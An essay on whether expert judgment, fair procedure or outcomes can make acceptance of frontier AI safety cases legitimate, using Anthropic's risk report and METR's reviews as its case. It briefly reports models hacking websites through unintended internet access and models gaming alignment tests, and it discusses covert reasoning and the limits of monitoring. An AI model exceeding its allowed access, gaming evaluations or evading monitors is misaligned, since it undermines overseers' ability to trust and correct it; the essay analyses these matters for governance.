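# Expert judgment, fair procedure and outcomes as grounds for accepting frontier AI safety cases

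## What is decided when a frontier AI safety case is accepted?

A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms, usually before a decision that would be hard to reverse. The practice began in Britain. The nuclear industry adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after disasters of their own, including the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Under this approach, the regulator sets a safety goal and the operator must show how it meets that goal.

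Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developer of such a model writes the case, and somebody then accepts or rejects it. Accepting a safety case means acting on it, and so allowing the risk that remains. With a frontier model, much of that risk falls on people who had no part in the decision. People disagree about whether expert judgment, a fair procedure, good outcomes or some mixture of these could make acceptance legitimate, either in the eyes of those affected or regardless of what they think.

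### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective usually appears at the top as a single claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a template for cyber misuse whose top-level claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the model would not make conventional cyberattacks any more dangerous in a realistic setting, even with its safeguards off, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Developers keep splitting claims until each is small enough to test, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes. They support the smallest claims with evidence, such as test results and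 reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

The scope of a safety case is the context of use, which covers who can access the model, how they access it, which safeguards are running, and how long the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which anyone with a free account can use the model, and the developer must write a new case once the model's abilities grow past a stated margin. They also put the burden of proof on the developer. A system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, and proof that the developer ran the best available tests is not enough by itself.

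No safety case brings the risk to zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the standard terms "inherent risk" for the level before safeguards and "residual risk" for what remains once they are in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example. A developer cannot remove every fact about dangerous weapons from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to refuse harmful requests. Because the ratings work imperfectly, it then adds a further layer of safety training. Some risk still remains, and the ratings also teach the model to flatter its users. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

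Engineers themselves have doubts about safety cases. Habli and colleagues concede that a safety case can become mere paperwork. An official review stressed this danger after Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, because no safety case can rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of.

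### An invented release

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. In its safety case, the developer argues that the chance of this accident in the first year is below 1 in 10,000, or fewer than 0.1 expected deaths. Three of the four outside reviewers agree. The fourth says the evidence supports only an upper limit of 1 in 100, or up to 10 expected deaths. Many of the people the accident could kill will never use the model.

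The fourth reviewer need not believe that the accident is likely. Barrett and colleagues separate the probability stated in a claim from the confidence that the argument for it deserves. If a forecaster predicts sun, and such predictions have failed 1 time in 20, the forecast deserves 95% confidence. Here the forecast is the developer's claim that the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000. Suppose a decision-maker has 95% confidence in the developer's argument, and puts the chance at 1 in 100 if the argument fails. For an accident that would kill 1,000 people, expected deaths are then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6. That is six times the developer's figure of 0.1, and most of it comes from the 5% of doubt. Even 95% confidence is hard to reach. For a fragment of a cyber case with only seven components, all of which had to hold, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each component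 to have 95% confidence in the whole fragment.

### Three questions in one signature

Whoever accepts a frontier AI safety case takes a position on whether its argument is sound, whether the residual risk is tolerable, and who is entitled to make those judgments. It is easy to answer one of these questions and wrongly assume that doing so settles the other two.

An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when the premises are also true. So far, the four reviewers disagree only about soundness. That standard is somewhat flexible. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, borrow from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification or model that is strictly false but true enough for the decision in hand. What is true enough for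 an office chatbot may not be for a release that could kill 1,000 people, so a verdict on soundness already depends a little on the stakes. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to generate safety documents, which can look coherent without any human understanding behind them, so a signature is weaker evidence than it used to be that the signer understood the argument.

If the fourth reviewer were persuaded and all four agreed on 1 in 10,000, they would still have to decide whether that is low enough. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By that limit, the developer's argument could be sound and the risk still a thousand times too high. Buhl and colleagues chose their number for illustration, and no test of the model could show that it is the right one. Standards writers have long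 distinguished between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. In the first edition of their guide to safety standards, ISO/IEC, the two main international standards bodies, treated "evaluating the risk" and "judging the safety" as separate considerations. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the international vocabulary for electrical engineers, makes tolerability depend on "the current values of society", which reviewers cannot learn from a test report.

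The remaining question is whether the person deciding is entitled to decide, since someone can be right about both the argument and the risk and still lack that entitlement. David Estlund gives the example of a doctor in *Making Truth Safe for Democracy*, the opening chapter of his book *Democratic Authority*. We sensibly defer to the doctor's knowledge, but the doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. The people whom the hypothetical release would expose to risk have not consented to it. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In frontier AI, the developer's own executives mostly make the decision. In its assessment of one developer's framework, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports no evidence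 that the company had asked the public what level of risk it would accept.

Feakins and colleagues write that the "relevant and affected stakeholders" must decide how much residual risk they will tolerate, but later write that the risk owner decides. These statements are consistent only if the risk owner is accountable to the people affected. The stakeholders Feakins and colleagues give as examples are regulators, users and developers, which leaves out bystanders. Habli and colleagues go further and want the developer to argue that benefits and tolerable residual risks are distributed equitably among everyone affected, and that no group bears risk without any benefit. By that standard, the developer of the hypothetical release would have to explain what people who never use the model would gain from it.

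### Legitimacy and its neighbours

This entitlement is usually called legitimacy, the moral standing of a decision that entitles its makers to impose it on others, including those who disagree. Philosophers developed the idea mainly for states, which issue commands and enforce them. An AI developer exposes bystanders to a risk without issuing or enforcing commands, so the question is whether it may expose them to that risk rather than whether they must obey. Most of the arguments about legitimacy still apply, but we shouldn't assume that all of them do.

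Legitimacy differs from both truth and legality. The developer's limit of 1 in 10,000 could be correct even if the developer had bribed every reviewer. Applbaum shows in *Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom* that something can be legitimate without being legal, or legal without being legitimate. An independent commission judged NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo illegal but legitimate. After the disputed American election of 2000, Richard Gephardt, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, agreed that George W. Bush would be the next president but would not call him legitimate when an interviewer pressed him. Similarly, a release that is legal only because no legislature has addressed the subject may still be illegitimate.

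Justice is more closely related to legitimacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes two ways to distinguish them. John Rawls treats legitimacy as the weaker requirement, so institutions can be legitimate without being just, but just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks each can occur without the other, because justice concerns what social order a state imposes and legitimacy concerns how the state imposes it. On either view, a body with every right to decide on the release in the invented example could still spread the risk unfairly.

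Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision was rightfully made. Surveys can measure this belief, but it can be mistaken. When 52% of respondents in a poll said that Bush had won legitimately, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in a headline that he had legitimacy but that it was fragile, as though he could lose it if a few people changed their minds. Applbaum points out that if "legitimate" meant "believed to be legitimate", nobody could answer the pollster's question without first seeing the results of the poll. He also notes that in most cultures, for most of history, women mistakenly believed that their husbands had legitimate authority over them. Similarly, a survey in which most people trusted the developer's decision would be evidence about trust, not about whether the decision was legitimate.

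### Three views of what makes acceptance legitimate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of legitimacy by the source of legitimacy they propose: the will of the citizens (will-based), some advantage in knowledge (belief-based), or facts about what is right or good (fact-based). The epistemic, procedural and outcome views match these categories only roughly.

On the epistemic view, acceptance is legitimate when it rests on the judgment of those best able to judge correctly. This view is close to the belief-based conception. Peter (2019) defends a version of its central claim, that expertise can ground legitimate authority, but holds that mutual accountability still matters. The match is only approximate because, on some belief-based theories, a large electorate judges better than a few specialists, so someone could hold the epistemic view and still want a vote.

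On the procedural view, acceptance is legitimate when it results from a fair procedure, whether or not the answer is correct. Will-based conceptions are the closest to this view, since they base legitimacy on people's consent, on reasons that all can share, or on equal participation. But some of them require no actual procedure. Under a theory of hypothetical consent, for example, legitimacy depends only on what people would agree to under ideal conditions, which a philosopher can work out alone.

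According to the outcome view, acceptance is legitimate when it leads, or can be expected to lead, to good results. The standard fact-based example is utilitarianism, which judges institutions by the happiness they produce. Other fact-based theories appeal to duties rather than results. When legitimacy depends on expected results, someone has to predict them, so the outcome view then also relies on expert judgment.

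Peter (2020), who proposed the division into fact-based, belief-based and will-based conceptions in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, says that it cuts across the more familiar contrast between procedure and substance. How to classify a theory can be unsettled, as with Joseph Raz's. Raz holds that an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by following their own judgment. Philosophers often class this theory as fact-based, but the Encyclopedia also classes it as belief-based, because it puts those who know best in charge. *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, a reply to Peter, argues that the fact-based conception may collapse into the will-based one, depending on whether people's attitudes determine truths about what we ought to do.

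### Sound or unsound, fair or unfair

The views lead to different verdicts when soundness and fairness vary independently. For the invented release, suppose the chance of the accident is below 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is unsound. The second figure is a stipulation, since an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. Assume also that the best judges can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and that the model's benefits are worth 0.1 expected deaths but not 10. In the fair procedure, the people exposed to the risk, or representatives they chose, hear all four reviewers and have a real say in the decision, while in the unfair one the developer's executives decide among themselves.

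| Case | Epistemic view | Procedural view | Outcome view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument, fair procedure | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Sound argument, unfair procedure | Legitimate | Not legitimate | Legitimate |
| Unsound argument, fair procedure | Not legitimate | Legitimate | Not legitimate by expected results; by actual results, legitimate unless the accident happens |
| Unsound argument, unfair procedure | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | Same as the row above |

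The outcome column uses expected deaths in the first two rows and agrees with the epistemic view there. Someone who counts only what actually happens gets an odd answer in the last two rows. If the chance of the accident in the first year is 1 in 100, that year passes without it 99 times out of 100, so they would nearly always judge a reckless release to have been legitimate.

A safety case can make a sound argument and still be accepted through an unfair procedure. For example, executives might release a model that is no more dangerous than the developer said, while bystanders learn of the release from the news. Defenders of the epistemic view think the sound argument is enough to justify the decision. Proceduralists reply that the executives had no right to make it, even though they judged the danger correctly.

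In the case with the unsound argument and the fair procedure, the representatives listen to all four reviewers and side with the three who favor acceptance, but the fourth is right. Their decision is legitimate on the procedural view, even for the people whom the accident would kill, but it was never legitimate on the epistemic view. The representatives could check for themselves whether they had heard everyone, but with one reviewer in four dissenting, they had no comparable way to check whether the argument was sound.

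## Who accepts these safety cases today?

For the most capable models, the developer's own executives usually decide whether the developer's argument is good enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its rules for this decision and a long example of it, so we can follow one case from first draft to outside reviews.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a 186-page assessment of catastrophic risks from the models the company was running on July 15, 2026. Its section on misalignment is structured like a safety case, with eight main claims, some of which have narrower sub-claims. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and two models that Anthropic had not released. The stronger unreleased model, Model 2, was already heavily used inside the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Researchers were using it to write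 software and generate training data.

So Anthropic was deciding whether to continue with models it was already using or selling, not whether to launch a new one. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed in public. For a significantly riskier model that stays inside the company, it has 30 days after recognizing the risk to publish the analysis, and staff can use the model in the meantime.

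### From draft to signature

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The August report also includes a review by Claude. The draft and comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy. They make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy.

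After approving the report, they send it to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors and have no financial interest in the company. A report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The policy gives directors no vote on other reports, though they could presumably dismiss a chief executive whose judgment they distrusted.

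Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version also leaves out so much that an outside reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusion. Anthropic calls its models "highly capable" if it concludes either that they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The executives, the board or the trust decide whether the public version leaves out too much. The trust can also request a review at any time, but the blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

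When a review is compulsory, Anthropic picks the reviewers in consultation with the board and with the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust do theirs, but even then the two executives would already have signed.

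### The argument Anthropic accepted

The longest argument in the report concerns misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims its developer would reject. Anthropic calls a computation inside the model misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model.

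Anthropic splits the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances. For each part, it multiplies the probability of the misalignment by the expected harm and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then adds the three products to get the total risk. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms, and Anthropic does express its claims in words rather than numbers. It calls unknown broad misalignment "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if such misalignment exists anyway.

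The first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning toward a goal without leaving any trace in their written working. Anthropic concedes that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. It also argues that a model planning serious sabotage would have to think about it at length and so would get caught at least once. That argument depends on good monitoring, and Anthropic's monitoring record is mixed. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

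According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded from the eight claims that the risk was "very low", but raised its rating to "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE says the hacking incidents led Anthropic to raise the rating from February's "very low". Either way, Anthropic judged the risk acceptable and kept the models running.

### What METR concluded

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment argument. The policy does not seem to have required a review, since Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the threshold for automated research and the trust had not asked for one. METR published its findings on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), 67 days after Anthropic's report came out and 97 days after the date that report describes.

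The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their text. It did neither, and they say its feedback led to minor edits but didn't change any conclusion.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

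METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it, which none of the four reviewers in the invented release did. If Anthropic's methods might have produced a verdict of "low" even when the risk was higher, the verdict is weak evidence, and METR needs another reason to agree with it. The models' limited ability is a reasonable one, but it weakens as the models improve. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, as Buhl and colleagues hold, METR's review seems to give more reason to send the case back than to accept it. The review had no formal effect on the decision.

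Earlier in 2026, outside experts had also endorsed a conclusion of Anthropic's while finding its case inadequate. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

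METR had much fuller access when it studied automated research that autumn. Anthropic had said, with less confidence than before, that its early warning threshold had not been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own assessment of its models' abilities determines whether outside review becomes compulsory, and here well-informed outsiders were unsure that assessment was right.

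Readers can't check METR's reasoning very far either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the larger study behind that review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps, but the public still has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

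### How independent is the reviewer?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a METR team now had access much like an employee's. The company said it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who then report their conclusions. The same reason applies to any developer with secrets. Six METR employees moved into the company's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

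Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly misleading, since Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

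The point about authority seems stronger than the point about friends. METR's published reviews fault Anthropic's evidence, its monitoring and its reading of its own threshold, which one would not expect from a captured reviewer. But a candid reviewer can still have no power to stop anything, and a company that dislikes candor can choose another reviewer next time.

More independence wouldn't give auditors a settled standard to check safety cases against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors check a company's books against settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could verify or falsify. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught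 it to game such tests. An auditor of a safety case therefore has to exercise much the same judgment as the people who wrote it.

### Who decided that "low" was low enough?

METR's reviews mostly concern how large the risk is. Anthropic alone decided whether to take it. Its policy requires each report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and in August the company concluded that its continued work on AI passed a cost-benefit test. The benefits it listed included its safeguards, its support for some safety laws and the information it publishes. Mowshowitz sees merit in some of these but says Anthropic "cannot be objective" about the result.

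The biological section covers new weapons that could do much more damage than Covid. Anthropic called this risk low but not negligible, and its high estimate of the overall danger was 1 in 50 a decade. For each group that might want such a weapon, Anthropic put the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon is then used, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% a decade. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 a decade for a single group. Ten such groups at the top of every range would produce the 1 in 50 figure.

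Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are too small, and would not put the danger that low even in a world without AI. He separately objects that a 2% chance per decade would already make this a very important risk to contain. Better forecasting could narrow the dispute about the numbers, but it couldn't settle whether 2% a decade should be called low. Employees of the company that wants to proceed chose that word.

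Anthropic can also change the rules in its policy. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and since its previous risk report it had revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological weapons. Some revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast. Mowshowitz accepts that but wants a much higher bar for changes, particularly when a model is about to cross the old threshold, because people in a hurry to release something will find reasons why the rule shouldn't apply.

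The largest change came in February. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but it now says it cannot promise this alone, because if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. How much risk Anthropic will tolerate now depends partly on what its rivals do, and the people exposed to that risk have no more say over those rivals than over Anthropic.

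Anthropic's own policy says that the best arrangement would probably be a different one, in which third parties govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### What outsiders can do

Anthropic's procedure gave no one outside the company a veto in August. A few outside powers and promises do exist, and most are very new.

In the United States, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The commitments are voluntary.

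Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). Of the arrangements described here, the power over market access comes closest to a public veto. It is less clear how useful that power would be against a model like Model 2, which Anthropic runs internally and does not plan to sell.

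California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't need the state's approval before a release. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance framework. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is how Model 2 was being used.

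In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. In effect, they are asking a judge to veto further development, which nobody outside the companies had the power to do before.

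The table shows what each group did, or could have done, in the August decision. Everyone bears some of the risk of a catastrophe, so the last column lists what else each group stood to gain or lose.

| Actor | Judges the evidence | Sets the tolerable level | Can veto | Bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's specialists | Yes, and they write the case | No, though they advise | No | Yes, and they gain if the company does well |
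| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, with the final word | Yes, within a policy whose changes they propose | Yes | Yes, and they gain if the company does well |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | After the executives approve | The board approves changes to the policy and consults the trust | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Yes |
| METR | Yes, but after the decision | No | No | Yes |
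| European Commission | It may, since August 2 | Partly, through enforcement | It can restrict sales in Europe | Yes, as members of the public |
| Courts | Only if somebody sues | Only through a ruling | Possibly, by ordering a halt | Yes, as members of the public |
| Users of Claude | Only from what Anthropic and METR publish | No | No, though they can stop using it | Yes, in return for some benefit |
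| People who never use Claude | Only from what Anthropic and METR publish | No | No | Yes, with no direct benefit from using it |

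## Does sound expert judgment make acceptance legitimate?

METR was probably the best-placed outsider to judge Anthropic's argument about misalignment in August, but it had no power over the result. On the epistemic view, METR should decide if it judges the evidence more reliably than the company's executives do. If it also judges more reliably than the public does, it is hard to see what a public vote would add.

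### The argument for letting experts decide

Philosophers call rule by those who know more, because they know more, "epistocracy". Most people reject it as a way to run a country, but it looks more attractive for a technical question such as whether to accept a safety case. The strongest argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Some answers to the question of whether a model is safe enough are better than others.
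2. Some people judge those answers more reliably than the rest of us.
3. The stakes are high, and a wrong answer could kill people who never agreed to run the risk.
4. When the stakes are this high, the people who judge most reliably should decide.
5. So acceptance is legitimate when it rests on their judgment.

Premise 1 is hard to reject. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that if no political decision were better than another, we could hardly make sense of how we criticize politicians or choose between candidates. Similarly, if no answer about a model's safety were better than another, nobody would have a reason to test the model. Premise 2 is also modest if "expert" has Viehoff's thin meaning of someone who judges a subject more reliably than others do, with or without credentials.

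Most of the dispute is about premise 4. One defense of it comes from Raz's "service conception", the view that an authority should help people act on the reasons they already have. In Viehoff's version, we all have reason to do what morality requires, and sometimes another person can tell what that is more reliably than we can. Following that person's instructions is then a way of doing what we should have done anyway. The instructions replace our own assessment, because we would gain nothing by obeying only when we already agreed.

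In Viehoff's example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger already has a duty to help, and the best way to fulfil it is to do what the doctor says because he says it. An executive deciding whether to release a model similarly already has a duty not to endanger people recklessly. If they can't assess the evidence about the model's covert abilities, they will probably fulfil that duty better by listening to someone who can.

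In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan starts from the rights of the people who suffer the consequences of a decision. He imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One ignored the trial, one relied on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicted him for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none of these verdicts should stand, even if most juries are competent or the same jury decided its other cases well. He calls his conclusion the competence principle: it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way.

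The principle concerns how people reach a decision, so a jury can violate it and still reach the right verdict. Brennan imagines that he has bronchitis and his physician chooses a drug by consulting a witchdoctor, who reads its name in a bowl of alphabet soup. The physician has wronged him even if the drug happens to be the right one. By the same reasoning, executives who accepted a safety case they didn't understand would wrong bystanders even if the model never hurt anyone.

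Brennan also applies the principle to voters, arguing that only citizens with enough political competence should have the right to vote. A reader can reject that conclusion and still think the principle has some merit for safety cases.

### Estlund's objection

David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the answers than others, but he denies that anything follows about who should rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009), he calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In an example from Brennan, a nutritionist may know exactly what I should eat but still has no right to force me to eat it.

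This shows only that the argument has a gap, which some further premise might fill. Estlund gives a reason to think that expertise can't fill it. Suppose that one religion is true, and that its followers really do know best how people should live. If knowledge gave them authority, they would be entitled to rule everyone who mistakenly doubts them. Most of us think they wouldn't be, and Estlund's explanation is that their knowledge, though real, can't justify their power to people who reasonably fail to recognize it.

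Estlund requires a justification to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, rather than to everybody. Nearly every justification would fail if everybody had to accept it. For example, someone who believes that their own race has a right to rule others will reject most principles of equality, but that objection carries no moral weight. Estlund doesn't specify exactly which views are disqualified, though he mentions the crazy and the vicious.

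Some critics of this qualified-acceptability requirement think it elitist to disqualify anyone. Estlund replies that the alternative is to let Nazis veto otherwise sensible justifications. Others think he disqualifies too few people, because a mistaken point of view shouldn't be able to defeat a true one. He replies that even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

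The requirement is hard for any test of expertise to meet. Brennan explains how it would apply to an exam for voters. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about where to draw the line or what the exam should cover. They can also worry that the people who pass will share a hidden bias that outweighs their knowledge. Estlund calls this worry the demographic objection. It holds even without proof of the bias, as long as a reasonable person could suspect it and nobody can show that the suspicion is groundless.

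Reviewers of frontier AI are open to the same suspicion. Anthropic's requirement that reviewers have experience testing dangerous abilities is sensible, but it probably favors people who know one another and already think that careful developers should keep building. A bystander could wonder about that without being crazy or vicious.

### Which expert claims survive?

Viehoff reports several doubts about Estlund's requirement. One is whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. He also cites Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that the requirement doesn't block every argument for epistocracy.

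Brennan's argument may well survive, at least in part. He claims that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, which he calls the "anti-authority tenet", not that experts should be. The expert/boss fallacy is no objection to this, because a person can lack the right to decide without anyone else gaining it. Brennan concedes that a voter exam would still violate the qualified-acceptability requirement, which he accepts, but he argues that excluding incompetent voters is a smaller injustice than being ruled by them.

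Brennan may not need to concede so much with safety cases. Writing an exam that identifies competent voters is very difficult, but reasonable people of almost any outlook could agree that a reviewer who hasn't read a safety case, or can't explain its main argument, shouldn't approve it. The harder a standard is to meet, the more room reasonable people have to dispute it.

Lippert-Rasmussen also rejects the inference from expertise to authority, but for a different reason from Estlund's. The options available may depend on who is deciding, so less expert people with better options can make a better decision than experts, even if they don't pick the best option they have. For example, a company's experts might be able to choose only between releasing a model now and releasing it in a month, while a less expert public body could also require the company to insure the people at risk.

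Viehoff thinks that expertise can ground authority, but only under conditions that politics rarely meets. Since the authority is supposed to make up for our own unreliability, we must be better at recognizing the expert than at answering the original question. He calls this the identifiability condition. It is often easy to meet for practical skills, since I can tell whether shoes fit even if I can't make them. Moral expertise is harder to identify, because I can check someone's record of moral judgments only against my own moral views. People with different views will pick out different experts, so no single expert will have authority over all of them.

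These conditions apply to what Viehoff calls the expertise-obedience claim, that people must obey experts because they are experts. He separates it from the expertise-office claim, that experts should fill positions whose authority comes from elsewhere. He denies that experts have a right to such positions, or that the reasons for appointing them are usually conclusive. But he thinks there are some reasons to appoint them, even if the people affected can't tell who the experts are, as long as whoever makes the appointment can. On this view, a legislature could set up a safety regulator and staff it with specialists, and the regulator's authority would come from the legislature.

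Expertise is also limited because the evidence may not settle the question. Peter criticizes theories that base legitimacy on will, belief or fact alone, and defends a hybrid of them, which allows different cases to be treated differently. If the evidence clearly shows that a release would be reckless, a vote in favor shouldn't make it legitimate. But if the evidence leaves several answers reasonable, experts can't offer a better one, so something other than their knowledge has to justify the choice. Many decisions about frontier AI seem to be of this second kind, even setting aside the value judgments in the experts' own estimates.

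### When the expert gives no orders

These arguments mostly concern rulers, who tell people what to do, whereas a developer that releases a model doesn't tell bystanders to do anything. This difference affects some of the arguments more than others.

The service conception gives bystanders no justification for the release, because it explains why someone should follow instructions and they have received none. A reviewer's approval can't help them act better on their own reasons, because they aren't acting. The conception applies to the executives, and it gives them a good reason to stop when a more reliable judge says the model is too dangerous. A favorable review is less conclusive. The doctor on the plane can direct the rescue because the passenger already has a duty to save a life. The executives have no comparable duty to release a model, so a reviewer who convinces them that the risk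 is 1 in 10,000 has not yet given them permission to impose it.

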